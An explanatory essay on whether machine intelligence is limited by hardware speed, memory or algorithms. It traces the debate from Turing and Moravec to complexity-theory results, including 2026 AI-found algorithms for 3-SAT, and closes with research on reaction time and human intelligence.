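# Does intelligence depend on hardware speed, memory or algorithms?

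## Speed, memory or algorithms, and who first argued for each

To perform an intelligent task, a computer needs fast enough hardware, enough memory, and an algorithm that uses both. Since the 1940s, researchers have disagreed about which of these limits machine intelligence. Some have blamed slow hardware. Others have blamed memory that is too small, badly organised, or missing the right contents. A third group has argued that nobody yet knows the right algorithm, and that a faster machine would only run the wrong one faster. The answer affects where research money should go and how far AI could still improve if the supply of computer chips stopped growing.

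In this debate, *speed* means the number of elementary operations a machine performs per second, and *compute* means the total number of operations it uses on a task. A slow machine can use as much compute as a fast one by running longer. For example, a machine that performs a million operations a second for 1,000 seconds performs a billion operations, as many as a machine a thousand times faster performs in one second. If both follow the same procedure on the same input, they give the same answer. The slower machine only takes longer, though the delay matters a good deal in tasks such as steering a car.

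*Memory* covers what a system can store and retrieve, including how the store is organised and how fast the machine can read it. An *algorithm* is the procedure the system follows, including any procedure by which it learns. The *binding limit* is the resource that would improve performance most if it were increased while the others stayed fixed. It can differ between tasks on the same machine and can shift as hardware and programs change.

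### Turing and the Dartmouth proposal

The British mathematician Alan Turing, whose work of 1936 founded the theory of computation, at first argued that memory mattered most. His lecture of February 1947, reprinted in *The Essential Turing* (2004), described the Automatic Computing Engine, a machine he was designing for the National Physical Laboratory in London. He argued that speed would make such a machine commercially valuable, but that without a large store it could manage only "rather trivial operations". He called storage capacity "the more fundamental requirement". His design held data as pulses of sound travelling down 200 tubes of mercury, with 1,024 binary digits in each. Turing thought the total, about 200,000 digits, was comparable with the memory of a minnow. The machine also had to reach stored items quickly. The average wait would be about half a millisecond, compared with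 32 microseconds to add two numbers.

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, replaced the question "Can machines think?" with an imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He then asked whether one particular computer could play the game well if it had adequate storage, suitably increased speed and an appropriate programme. He thus raised all three factors that later accounts emphasised, and he gave a rough answer on each.

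Turing reported estimates of the brain's storage capacity that ranged from 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits. He favoured the lower end and would have been surprised if the imitation game needed more than 10^9, about half his figure for the contents of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. The computer he was using at Manchester held about 165,000 digits, but he considered a store of 10^7 practicable with existing techniques. He thought the machines probably didn't need to be any faster, because the parts that correspond to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells do. He concluded that the problem was "mainly one of programming".

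Turing also estimated how much work the programming would take. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish it. That comes to roughly 1.1 billion digits, almost exactly the storage he thought the game required, so his programming problem was largely one of filling a memory. He wanted a quicker way and proposed a "child machine", a simple program that would learn from a teacher. He compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, and added that for his purposes mechanism and writing were almost the same thing. Because a computer keeps its instructions in the same store as its data, memory and algorithms are harder to separate from each other than from speed.

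McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) also thought programming was a bigger obstacle than hardware. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, which gave the field its name, they asked for money to bring ten people together for two months in the summer of 1956. They granted that existing speeds and memories might be too small to simulate many of the brain's higher functions. But "the major obstacle is not lack of machine capacity", they wrote, but the inability to write programs that took full advantage of existing machines. One of the four proposers, Nathaniel Rochester, knew hardware well, having been jointly responsible for the design of IBM's 701 computer. They also explained why speed alone might not be enough. A machine that can check whether an answer is right can in principle try every possible answer in order, but they dismissed this method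 as inefficient and called for a theory of how large a calculation a given problem requires.

These were informed guesses, made before anyone had a program to measure. Turing's thousandfold margin in speed was also flawed, because he compared one electronic component with one nerve cell. A brain has billions of cells working at once, while his computer took its steps more or less one at a time.

### Moravec's case for raw power

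Two decades of programming had achieved less than the founders of artificial intelligence hoped. In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976), Hans Moravec, who worked on computer vision at Stanford University, argued that this was because computers were about a million times too weak, and that the shortage of computing power was distorting the whole field.

Moravec based his main estimate on human eyesight. The optic nerve contains about a million fibres, so he treated what the eye sends to the brain as a million-pixel picture. Neurons near the retina perform simple operations on this picture, such as picking out edges. The visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one such operation. Moravec assumed that an equal thickness of cortex also performs one operation, so each picture passes through about a thousand operations. The eye handles ten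 pictures a second, so the visual system performs about 10,000 operations a second, each on a full million-pixel picture.

Moravec used the PDP-10, the standard computer of AI research at the time, for the comparison. A carefully hand-written filter needed at least ten seconds for a picture of 256 by 256 pixels, about a sixteenth of a million, and so 160 seconds for a full million. The eye and brain performed 10,000 such operations a second, which made them 10,000 × 160, or 1.6 million, times faster. Moravec reduced this figure by roughly a factor of ten because a flexible computer can skip the parts of a picture that do not matter, and settled on 100,000 PDP-10s as the equal of human vision.

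A second calculation was based on changes of state rather than vision. With 40 billion neurons, each either firing or silent and able to switch once a millisecond, the nervous system could generate 40 trillion bits a second. The PDP-10 could generate 10 million at most. Moravec called the difference "about a million". Few researchers had even the 10 million to themselves. He estimated that sharing the machine with other users reduced it by a factor of ten, and that a convenient programming language could reduce it by another factor of a hundred, leaving perhaps 10,000 bits a second.

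Moravec used an analogy with flight to explain what this gap meant. He argued that flying is almost impossibly hard without a strong enough engine, but that "with enough power anything will fly", even a roof shingle, and engineers can refine the aerodynamics after flying some bad aeroplanes. In support, he noted that octopuses, birds and mammals evolved clever behaviour separately, which suggested to him that intelligence is easier to build than people assume.

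Moravec claimed that "known brute force solutions" existed for most AI problems and that only weak machines kept researchers from using them. The best part of his argument is a more modest claim about how research works. With more power, people could run rival schemes that were then impractical, compare them by experiment, and learn from the results how to improve them. On this reading, speed is a means of finding algorithms, and the argument doesn't require that speed can replace them.

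Moravec admitted in the essay that AI's results had been "embarrassingly sparse", even though computers had improved tenfold every five years since the field's early days. He took this as a sign of how far the hardware still had to go. That may be right, since an aircraft engine ten times better is no use if take-off requires one a million times better. But by this reasoning, disappointing progress could not count against his view until hardware had improved the full millionfold.

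### McCarthy's reply and the slow-run test

John McCarthy, who had co-written the Dartmouth proposal and was by then also at Stanford, wrote a page of numbered objections within weeks. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, McCarthy (1976) saw no guarantee that current AI ideas would produce human-level intelligence or vision even with a billion times more processing power, a thousand times what Moravec considered necessary. He thought existing computers could reach human-level intelligence, and perhaps human-level vision, if someone programmed them well enough. He called the claim about known brute-force solutions "simply false".

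He found the example of animals less persuasive than Moravec did. Brains evolved, he pointed out, and evolution could not produce everything a designer could build, so the fact that animals think with nerve nets does not show that machines must. But he conceded that the *shortest* path to artificial intelligence "may well include the million-fold increase". The two men therefore disagreed mainly about what was missing, and less about what would be useful.

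McCarthy's last objection was that if a brute-force solution to vision existed, somebody could demonstrate it on existing machines, one picture at a time. By Moravec's figures, each picture has to pass through a thousand operations of 160 seconds each, which would take 160,000 seconds, or a little under two days. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time on his research. On the KL-10, a newer model, the run would take 32,000 seconds, or about nine hours.

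This slow-run test separates speed from compute. A slow machine that runs for longer can perform the same number of operations as a fast one, so slowness cannot explain a failure to interpret a single photograph in two days. If such a program had worked, speed would have been the obvious obstacle to matching human sight. But in 1976 nobody had the program. Moravec counted a thousand operations in his estimate without specifying what they were. The filter he timed stood in for hundreds of others that no one had specified, and a computer cannot run an unspecified operation at any speed. McCarthy had the stronger case on the narrow question of whether a solution was already known and only lacked the hardware to run it.

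However, the test measures only the time needed to run a finished program, not the time needed to find one. Suppose a researcher wants to try a hundred versions of a vision program on a hundred pictures each, a modest plan for experimental work. At 160,000 seconds a run, the 10,000 runs would take about fifty years. On a machine 100,000 times faster, they would take less than five hours. In his essay, Moravec had made much the same point about simulating a proposed network of processors on an ordinary computer. He wrote that the slowness would allow researchers to try only the most trivial things, "and not many of these". A missing algorithm can thus limit what a machine does today while speed limits how soon anyone finds that algorithm, which is compatible with McCarthy's concession about the shortest path.

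The test also assumes there is enough memory. The main memory of a PDP-10 held about 9.4 million bits. A million-pixel picture at eight bits a pixel would fill most of it, leaving little room for the program or intermediate results. Moravec had qualified his own timing with "if storage constraints permitted it". A disk could hold the overflow, but the test would then take even longer.

Moravec (1978) held to his position in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, repeating both the vision estimate and the sentence about brute-force solutions. He was more precise about the gap, saying that machines were a hundred thousand to a million times too slow in those functions "for which humans are specially wired", such as seeing and hearing. He also cited a new example, a chess program from Northwestern University that had won the Minnesota Open Championship in March 1977 on a computer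 about twenty times as fast as those used by earlier chess programs. The win suggests that speed helped, but a single victory cannot show how much was due to the faster computer and how much to the program.

### Feigenbaum and stored knowledge

While Moravec and McCarthy argued about speed and ideas, another Stanford researcher, Edward Feigenbaum, was arguing for memory. He cared about what it contained, rather than the storage capacity Turing had wanted in 1947.

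His evidence came from DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of organic molecules from the readings of a mass spectrometer, an instrument that breaks molecules up and weighs the fragments. The task is hard because the same atoms can fit together in many ways, and the number of possible structures rises steeply as molecules get larger. *On Generality of Problem Solving* (Feigenbaum, Buchanan and Lederberg, 1971) reports that the program's old methods broke down on amines, a family of nitrogen compounds with far more possible structures than the families it had handled before. The team then gave the program special rules about amines, which it used to eliminate most structures before searching.

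The largest amine in their tests had 14.7 million possible structures. Rules for reading the mass spectrum cut these to about 1.3 million. Rules for reading a second measurement, nuclear magnetic resonance, which shows how many methyl groups a molecule contains, cut them to one. The amine problems took an average of about half a second of computer time each. Problems from earlier, simpler families had taken a few minutes with the older method, and Feigenbaum and colleagues expected that amines would have taken much longer still. Using knowledge therefore saved as much time as running the older method on a machine several hundred times faster. Not all of that knowledge was stored in advance, though, since cutting the 1.3 million candidates to one required a new measurement as well as the rules for reading it.

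From this Feigenbaum and colleagues argued that even people, the best general problem-solvers known, are weak outside their specialities; a chess master is unlikely to be an expert in algebra. According to Feigenbaum's note in the Stanford archive, the paper was the first to publish the generalisation "knowledge is power", from a talk he had given in 1968. Feigenbaum (1977) was blunter in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, writing that an intelligent program's power comes primarily from the specialist knowledge it uses and only "very secondarily" from its method of inference. He argued that programs must be "knowledge-rich, even if they are methods-poor".

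A system called PUFF, which diagnosed lung disease, came closer to a controlled test. Its builders took the reasoning procedure of MYCIN, an earlier program for infectious diseases, stripped out the medical rules and put in 55 new ones that they had drawn from a lung specialist. On 150 fresh cases PUFF agreed with the expert in roughly 90 to 100 per cent, depending on the disease and on how close a match the scoring demanded. Feigenbaum reported that the knowledge had taken less than fifty hours of the expert's time to collect. The procedure stayed the same while the contents of the store changed, and the program became competent in a new field. (Expert systems, as programs of this type came to be known, later ran into troubles that such a small example could not reveal.)

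PUFF's fifty-five rules take up almost no space, so capacity was never the obstacle. This form of the memory account is about what a program stores and how it is organised. Feigenbaum quoted two colleagues in the field, Goldstein and Papert, who saw the basic problem as how to represent large amounts of knowledge so that a program could use it effectively. A sceptic could answer that a rule telling a program what to conclude from a reading is a piece of procedure, and that Feigenbaum had really shown the value of better algorithms. PUFF suggests a workable way to separate the two. Material belongs to memory if someone can replace it without changing the procedure that reads it.

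### McCarthy's contrast between people and programs

Three decades after his reply to Moravec, McCarthy had not changed his mind. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, an introduction for general readers, McCarthy (2007) wrote that the computers of thirty years earlier, which Moravec had judged a million times too slow, had been fast enough "if only we knew how to program them".

McCarthy explained the position by comparing AI with human intelligence. The psychologist Arthur Jensen had suggested, as a working hypothesis, that all normal people have the same intellectual mechanisms and differ in intelligence because of quantitative differences in biochemistry and physiology. McCarthy took these quantities to be speed, short-term memory, and the ability to form accurate and easily retrieved long-term memories. He left it to psychologists' experiments to determine whether Jensen was right about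 people. In AI, he thought, the situation was the reverse. Programs had "plenty of speed and memory", and what they could do depended on which mechanisms their designers understood well enough to write down. His example was digit span, the number of digits a person can repeat back. Digit span correlates well with other intellectual abilities in children, but even the most limited computer can repeat thousands of digits, and this does not make it more intelligent.

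The two sides of the contrast are compatible, because what limits intelligence depends on what the systems being compared already share. Differences among people with the same mechanisms must come from quantities such as speed and memory, while differences among programs that all have speed to spare must come from their mechanisms.

McCarthy went further, writing that whenever a computer needs a great deal of computation to do as well as a person, this *demonstrates* that its designers do not understand the mechanisms the task requires. This rule is perhaps too hard to argue with, because under it every success of fast hardware counts as evidence of a missing algorithm, much as every disappointment counted as evidence of slow hardware under Moravec's million-fold threshold. Also, if the human brain itself needs a lot of computation, the rule does not show that a method needing less exists,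 and Moravec's estimate of 10,000 picture operations a second was an argument that the brain does need a lot.

McCarthy also assumed that mechanisms get into a program because a designer understands them and puts them there. Turing meant his child machine to avoid that step. McCarthy expected someone to make the idea work eventually, but in 2007 he thought programs did not yet understand language well enough to learn much by reading.

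## What the theory of computation says about trading speed, memory and algorithms

In 1936 Turing described a single machine that could imitate any other. It reads a coded description of the other machine and then carries out that machine's steps one at a time. All general-purpose computers have this ability, called *universality*, so any of them can run any program given enough time and storage. Speed alone therefore affects only how soon an answer comes, a fact that McCarthy's slow-run test relied on.

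Foresight Institute's *Intelligence and the Chinese Room*, a short essay, extends the point to intelligence. Some people pass tests that others would fail however long they had. But if a computer program can be intelligent, a patient person with a printout of it, a pencil and enough paper could follow its instructions by hand and reach the same answers. This is the Chinese Room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. The essay estimates that the person would be roughly a quadrillion times slower than the computer. At that rate, one second of the computer's work would take the person about 32 million years.

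Universality assumes that the machine can keep running for as long as it needs, so it does not cover a system that must answer after a fixed number of steps, as a transformer (the kind of network behind current language models) does in a single pass. It also does not guarantee that a suitable program exists. Logicians proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can settle every question in certain areas of mathematics, such as whether a given sentence of first-order logic is a theorem. Some critics concluded that computers could never match people, who prove theorems all the time. McCarthy answered that people can't guarantee to solve every such problem either.

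### How much a faster machine helps

The value of extra speed depends on how quickly the work grows with the size of the problem. Comparing every pair among *n* items takes about n² steps. Trying every subset of *n* items takes 2^n steps, because each new item doubles the number of subsets. Suppose one machine can perform a trillion steps in the time available, and another is 1,000 times faster.

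| Steps the method needs | Largest *n* on the slower machine | Largest *n* on the faster machine |
|---|---|---|
| n | 1 trillion | 1,000 trillion |
| n² | 1 million | about 32 million |
| 2^n | 39 | 49 |

A machine that is 1,000 times faster can use the n² method on problems about 32 times larger in the same time, since 32 is roughly the square root of 1,000. With the 2^n method it can handle only ten more items, because each added item doubles the work and ten doublings multiply it by about 1,000.

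A better algorithm can do much more for a problem of the second type. A method that needed 2^(n/2) steps would let the slower machine handle 79 items. The machine would have to run about 600 billion times faster to handle that many with the old method.

How fast the work grows with the size of the problem matters to the argument between Moravec and McCarthy. Moravec's estimate for vision assumed a fixed number of simple operations on each picture, so the work grew in proportion to the number of pixels, and a machine a million times faster could process a million times as many pixels in the same time. The Dartmouth proposal dismissed the method of trying every possible answer in order, for which the work usually grows like 2^n, where n is the number of items in the problem. With that method, a machine a million times faster can handle only about twenty more items in the same time.

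### A table of every answer

Memory could in principle replace almost everything else. The philosopher Ned Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, imagined a machine whose programmers had written out every sensible conversation of a given length. The machine would need only a very short algorithm. When the judge in an imitation game types something, it finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and types out the next line.

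The table would be too large to store. With 30 symbols (the letters, a space and some punctuation), there are 30^100 possible questions of 100 characters, or about 5 × 10^147, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Most of those questions are gibberish. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated that ordinary English carries only about one bit per character, which would leave some 2^100, or 10^30, questions that a person might plausibly type. But a conversation of ten such questions could go 2^1000, or about 10^301, ways, so even without the gibberish the table grows exponentially with the length of the conversation.

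A very large memory is also slow to read, for purely physical reasons. If the machine works through a question one character at a time, it needs only about a hundred steps to find its entry in the table. But if each of the 10^148 entries took up a cubic nanometre, the table would be about two trillion trillion light years across, and a signal would need at least that many years to cross it.

Block was attacking the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. He argued that his machine would have that capacity and yet have "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers had done all the thinking beforehand. He concluded that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour. Critics objected that nobody could ever build the table. Block had expected this objection and thought it irrelevant, because he was attacking a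 claim about what intelligence means, and a merely possible machine was enough for that.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson took the table's size more seriously in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). The table shows that, for a test of any fixed length, some program passes. Anyone who thinks no computer could pass must therefore be claiming that the size or running time of every successful program grows too fast as the conversation gets longer. Aaronson thought this difference in growth also offered a principled reason to treat the table differently from a person, since the table grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, while a person uses the same brain for a long conversation as for a short one.

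Aaronson's point shows that storage can replace an algorithm only where the number of situations is small. Chess programs, for instance, use complete tables for endgames with a handful of pieces. This doesn't fully answer Block, who could say that a compact program with the same behaviour might also lack something, but the dispute over what limits machines doesn't depend on that.

### A search through every program

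Levin search, which Leonid Levin published in 1973, is at the opposite extreme. It needs a short program and modest storage, but an enormous amount of compute. It runs every possible program side by side, shortest first, and checks each one's output. A program of *L* bits gets about 1/2^L of the total running time. If some program of *L* bits would solve the problem in *t* steps, the search succeeds within roughly 2^L × *t* steps, without anyone having to know in advance which program to look for.

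Each additional bit in the solution program doubles the search time. On a computer that performs 10^18 operations a second, the search for an 80-bit program that runs in 1,000 steps takes about 38 years. If the program is 100 bits long, about the length of a twelve-letter word in ordinary computer text, the search takes 40 million years. Useful programs are normally thousands of times longer than 100 bits.

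Levin search also needs a way to check answers, which exists for sums and proofs but not for most things people do. Marcus Hutter extended the idea to an agent that acts in an unknown world and receives rewards. The ideal form of this agent, AIXI, considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, gives shorter ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because it would have to sum over infinitely many programs, some of which never stop.

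Hutter therefore defined a bounded version, AIXI-*tl*. It considers only policies (programs that choose actions) of at most *l* bits that take at most *t* steps per decision. Before acting, it searches for proofs, up to a fixed length, that particular policies never overestimate the reward they will earn. At each decision it runs every policy that passed and follows the one with the highest estimate. Hutter proved that AIXI-*tl* does at least as well as any other agent within the same limits whose estimates can be justified by a proof of the permitted length. Each decision takes on the order of 2^l × *t* steps, in addition to the very long initial search for proofs.

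So in one sense the algorithm for general intelligence is already known, and only compute is lacking. This is the strongest theoretical argument for raw computing power, but it is almost useless in practice because nobody knows how short the shortest good learning program is. The human genome has about three billion letters, or six billion bits, which gives a crude upper limit on how much an infant inherits. Even if only a millionth of that mattered for learning, it would be 6,000 bits, and the search would multiply the computation needed by about 10^1806. Practical searches, including evolution and the training of neural networks, avoid this by building on partial successes, which blind enumeration does not do.

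### Trading time for memory

Programmers often trade time against memory. For example, checking every subset of 60 numbers to see whether one adds up to a given total takes about 10^18 steps and hardly any memory. In 1974 Ellis Horowitz and Sartaj Sahni proposed splitting the numbers into two groups of 30, storing the roughly one billion sums from each group in order, and looking for a pair, one from each group, that adds up to the total. This takes a few billion steps, so it saves as much time as a machine several hundred million times faster would, but the extra memory helps only someone who knows the method. In 1981 Richard Schroeppel and Adi Shamir found an algorithm that takes about as long but stores only tens of thousands of entries.

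For decades the worst-case exponent stayed at n/2. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of results from an unreleased OpenAI model, includes a method that takes 2^(0.49n) steps. For 60 numbers the smaller exponent would cut the work by a factor of about 1.5.

A program that runs for *t* steps can use at most about *t* cells of memory, because writing to each cell takes a step. In 1975 John Hopcroft, Wolfgang Paul and Leslie Valiant showed that the same computation can always be done with about t/log t cells if more steps are allowed. That remained the best general result for 50 years, until Williams (2025), in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space*, reduced the memory needed to about √(t log t) cells. Ignoring constant factors, a computation of a trillion steps would need about 25 billion cells by the older method and about six million by the new one.

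Williams's method divides the run into blocks of *b* steps. Each block depends on the results of only a few earlier blocks, which depend on a few earlier ones, and so on, forming a tree. James Cook and Ian Mertz had recently found a way to evaluate such trees in very little memory, by reusing space that already holds other intermediate values. The method needs about *b* cells for a single block, plus (t/b) × log t cells to keep track of the position in the tree. These two amounts are equal when *b* is about √(t log t), so the total memory is also on the order of √(t log t).

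The procedure saves memory but runs far longer than the original program, because it computes the same intermediate results over and over. The theorem also applies to multitape Turing machines, idealised computers that move along their storage one cell at a time, whereas real machines can jump to any address. For the simpler single-tape machines, the *OpenAI Math Collection* lists a simulation whose memory grows only as the two-fifths power of *t*.

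Theorists value the result because it implies that a cell of memory is, in one sense, more useful than a unit of time. Williams derived from it that some problems need memory only in proportion to *n* but take nearly n² steps on these machines. The difference arises because a machine can reuse memory but not time. Turing ranked storage above speed in 1947 for practical reasons, and this theorem doesn't show that he was right about intelligence.

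### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, a widely assumed limit on computers' ability to solve a problem called 3-SAT turned out to exist only because nobody had found the right algorithm. The input to 3-SAT is a list of conditions on *n* true-or-false variables. Each condition specifies a value for each of three variables and requires at least one of them to have its specified value. The problem is to decide whether any assignment of values meets all the conditions.

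Trying every assignment for a 3-SAT formula with *n* variables takes 2^n attempts. Researchers found faster methods, but the number of steps was always some constant raised to the power *n*. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that this was unavoidable. As Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), their Exponential Time Hypothesis says that, for some constant *c* greater than zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps. A good deal of theory came to depend on this guess. For example, it implied that the obvious way to find *k* mutually connected points in a network was essentially the best possible.

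The evidence for such guesses was weak. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces notes from two years earlier on two related conjectures. The first reason the notes give for believing each one is that many people had looked for a faster algorithm without finding it, which the notes call "not mathematical evidence".

Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal version of the company's model Claude found the core of a faster algorithm on 16 October, with no human input and 14 million tokens (word fragments) of output. A model at OpenAI independently found a different algorithm, and the proof checker Lean has verified both results. The new algorithms take about 2^(C × n × log log n / √log n) steps for some constant *C*. The fraction log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the exponent eventually falls below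 *cn* for every positive *c*, which refutes the hypothesis.

Anthropic's algorithm gains its advantage very slowly. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) describes how it turns the problem into a sum over a network in which each node shares a string of bits with every other node. Exhaustive search has to try both values of every shared bit. The algorithm instead rewrites the tests that keep shared strings equal as a combination of terms that take less computation, merges the nodes into groups and repeats the process. Each round cuts the exponent per bit by a factor of about √2 but squares the number of nodes. Halving the exponent therefore takes two rounds and raises the number of nodes to the fourth power.

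It brings no practical speed-up. Even if *C* were only 1, with logarithms to base 2, the exponent for 1,000 variables would be about 1,050, which is worse than the 1,000 for trying every assignment. The exponent would fall to half of *n* only at 2^256 variables, or about 10^77. The real constants are far less favourable. Majdoddin estimates that on general 3-SAT problems Anthropic's algorithm becomes faster than the best earlier ones at about 2^(2.2 × 10^12) variables. Refinements lower that to 2^(8.6 × 10^9), but no algorithm built on the same grid pattern could be faster below about 2^6,000. OpenAI's algorithm is no more usable. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input that would fit in any computer's memory.

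The damage to theory is also smaller than it first looked. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) return to a more cautious conjecture from 1990, the Satisfiability Hypothesis. It rules out only larger savings, such as an exponent of n^0.99, which the new algorithms don't come close to achieving. Many results that relied on the newer hypothesis still hold under the older one, with slightly smaller exponents. According to Computational Complexity, the algorithms also give nothing new for the subset-sum problem or the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities.

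This is a real but narrow success for the algorithmic account. For 27 years specialists had treated a barrier as probably permanent, and no increase in hardware speed could have removed it. The missing idea wasn't especially complicated. A month later Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary 18-page proof, which they developed with a good deal of help from ChatGPT, as Cook reported in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026). But compute also contributed to the discovery, since a large computer program found the algorithm.

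Other bounds also improved that month. OpenAI's model found a way to multiply two n-by-n tables of numbers in about n^2.25 steps, compared with n^3 for the method taught in school. Neural networks spend most of their time on this operation. For tables with 10,000 rows, the new method takes 1,000 times fewer steps if constant factors are ignored, but those factors have made earlier record-setting methods of this type impractical. Fortnow reported the result in *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026) and noted that the model had solved under 10 per cent of the problems it received.

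### A ceiling on efficiency

A Foresight Institute essay argues that better algorithms cannot replace speed indefinitely. It takes a measure of intelligence that includes speed and divides it by the number of operations the machine performs per second, which gives a measure of how much intelligence the program gets out of each operation. If better programming could raise this figure without limit, the person shuffling cards by hand in the Chinese Room could eventually run a superintelligence in real time. The essay treats that as clearly impossible and concludes that the figure must have an upper bound.

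The argument has a gap because it lets the person have as many cards and files as the program needs. With unlimited files, the person could use Block's table, look up one card per character and answer a 100-character question within minutes. To support its conclusion, the argument must also limit memory or account for the time it takes to fetch a card from an enormous file. A simpler argument avoids this problem. Any program has to read the question and write the answer, and each symbol takes at least one operation, so efficiency has a limit even with a perfect algorithm and unlimited storage.

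For a few tasks, we know the minimum amount of work precisely enough to tell how close existing programs come to it. Sorting a million items by comparing them in pairs takes at least 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case, because fewer could not distinguish all the possible orders. Merge sort, a method from the 1940s, never needs more than 19 million. Choosing comparisons more cleverly therefore can't make this kind of sorting much faster, which leaves faster hardware.

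Some well-defined problems have no best algorithm, although the essay also suggests that every such problem probably has one. Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that for certain artificial problems, every program can be replaced by one that is much faster on all but finitely many inputs, and that program can be replaced by a faster one in the same way. Each particular input still takes some minimum number of steps, so this doesn't remove the ceiling.

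The argument implies that AI could not keep improving forever on a fixed stock of chips, but it doesn't establish where the improvement would stop. Programs for reasoning or conversation could be within a factor of two of the best possible, as merge sort is, or a factor of a trillion away.

### Where real cognitive tasks fall

The growth rates that theorists prove or conjecture usually describe the hardest inputs of each size, and the inputs people care about may be much easier. 3-SAT is one of many NP-complete problems, for which nobody has found an algorithm that is fast on every input. Whether one exists is the open question known as P versus NP. Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) notes that good tools now solve or closely approximate many practical cases of these problems. Engineers routinely use programs that assign values to variables one at a time and, when they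 reach a contradiction, store a new condition to avoid repeating the mistake. Fortnow expects that no version of the October algorithm will ever beat this approach. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he adds that few real-world problems other than code-breaking would still need a fast algorithm for all NP-complete problems.

McCarthy noticed that people often solve particular NP-complete problems much faster than the general algorithms guarantee, although they can't do so for every such problem. He thought that success, for both people and programs, depended on properties of problems and methods that neither complexity theorists nor AI researchers had been able to identify precisely. For everyday thinking, those properties are still largely unidentified. Nobody has a formula for how the work of following an argument grows with its length, or even an agreed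 way to measure the size of such a task.

People do these tasks with a brain of limited size and in limited time, so some practical procedure must exist for problems of the size people handle. How fast the number of steps grows for larger problems is unknown, and the benefit of faster hardware depends on it. If planning *n* moves ahead takes about *n*² steps, a planner running a thousand times faster could look about 32 times as far ahead in the same time, but if each further move doubles the work, it could look only about ten moves further.

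## Mental speed, working memory and intelligence in people

People differ in how fast they respond and how much they can keep in mind, so psychologists can check whether either difference correlates with intelligence. Charles Spearman reported in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests have little in common, such as defining words and completing patterns. Psychologists use this tendency to measure intelligence, and summarise it in a single score called *general intelligence*, or *g*. IQ tests estimate *g* on a scale with an average of 100, and about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115.

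Many studies focus on *fluid intelligence*, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems by reasoning. A standard test is Raven's matrices. Each problem is a three-by-three grid of patterns with one missing, and the person works out the rules behind the rows and columns and picks the pattern that fits.

A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two scores go together. Its square is the share of the variation in one score that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for. If speed and IQ correlate at 0.4, that share is 16 per cent, and someone faster than 84 per cent of people would have an IQ of about 106 on average. That correlation would be fairly strong for intelligence research, where Wicherts and colleagues found an average of 0.26 across 2,442 results from 131 meta-analyses (studies that pool earlier studies). But it wouldn't show whether speed affects IQ, IQ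 affects speed, or something else, such as health or motivation, affects both.

### Reaction times

The simplest tests of mental speed require almost no thought. In a typical one, used in *How Speededness of a Reasoning Test and the Complexity of Mental Speed* (Borter, Schlegel and Troche, 2023), 200 participants watched one, two or four rectangles on a screen and pressed the matching key as soon as a plus sign appeared in one of them. They took an average of 263 milliseconds with one rectangle, 321 with two and 402 with four.

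Arthur Jensen, whose hypothesis about shared mental mechanisms McCarthy borrowed, thought that speed in such elementary steps was a basic cause of general intelligence. *Working memory*, the small amount of information a person can hold and manipulate at once, fades within seconds unless the person keeps refreshing it. Jensen reasoned that someone who completes each step faster can finish more steps before the information fades, so a difference of a few milliseconds per step could determine whether a person solves a hard problem.

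In Jensen's theory, slow mental processing causes people to forget intermediate results. A computer's memory keeps these results for as long as necessary, so speed could limit people in a way that it doesn't limit machines.

Reaction time and intelligence are moderately correlated. Sheppard and Vernon (2008), in *Intelligence and speed of information-processing*, reviewed 172 studies with 53,542 participants and found that people with higher test scores were faster. For some measures, the correlation was stronger when the speed task was more complex. Der and Deary (2017), in *The relationship between intelligence and reaction time varies with age*, report that the correlations in that review ranged from −0.22 for a task with one possible response to −0.40 for a task with eight. The correlations are negative because people with higher scores had shorter reaction times.

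Der and Deary's data came from 2,196 people in the west of Scotland, aged about 30, 50 or 69. Within each age group, the correlation between response time and test score was around −0.3 for the simplest task and between −0.44 and −0.53 for a task with four choices. When they combined the three groups, the correlation for the four-choice task was −0.58, stronger than in any single group. Older people were slower and scored lower, so age differences produced part of the combined correlation.

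Most intelligence tests also have a time limit, which could itself create a link with speed. Borter and colleagues found a correlation of −0.42 between reaction time and a timed reasoning test, which fell to −0.32 when they removed the estimated effect of the time limit. They also separated the part of reaction time that was the same in all three conditions from the part that grew with the number of choices. Reasoning had a correlation of only −0.07 with the constant part, but −0.48 with the growing part. This suggests that the link comes from making the decision, not from how quickly people see the signal or move a finger.

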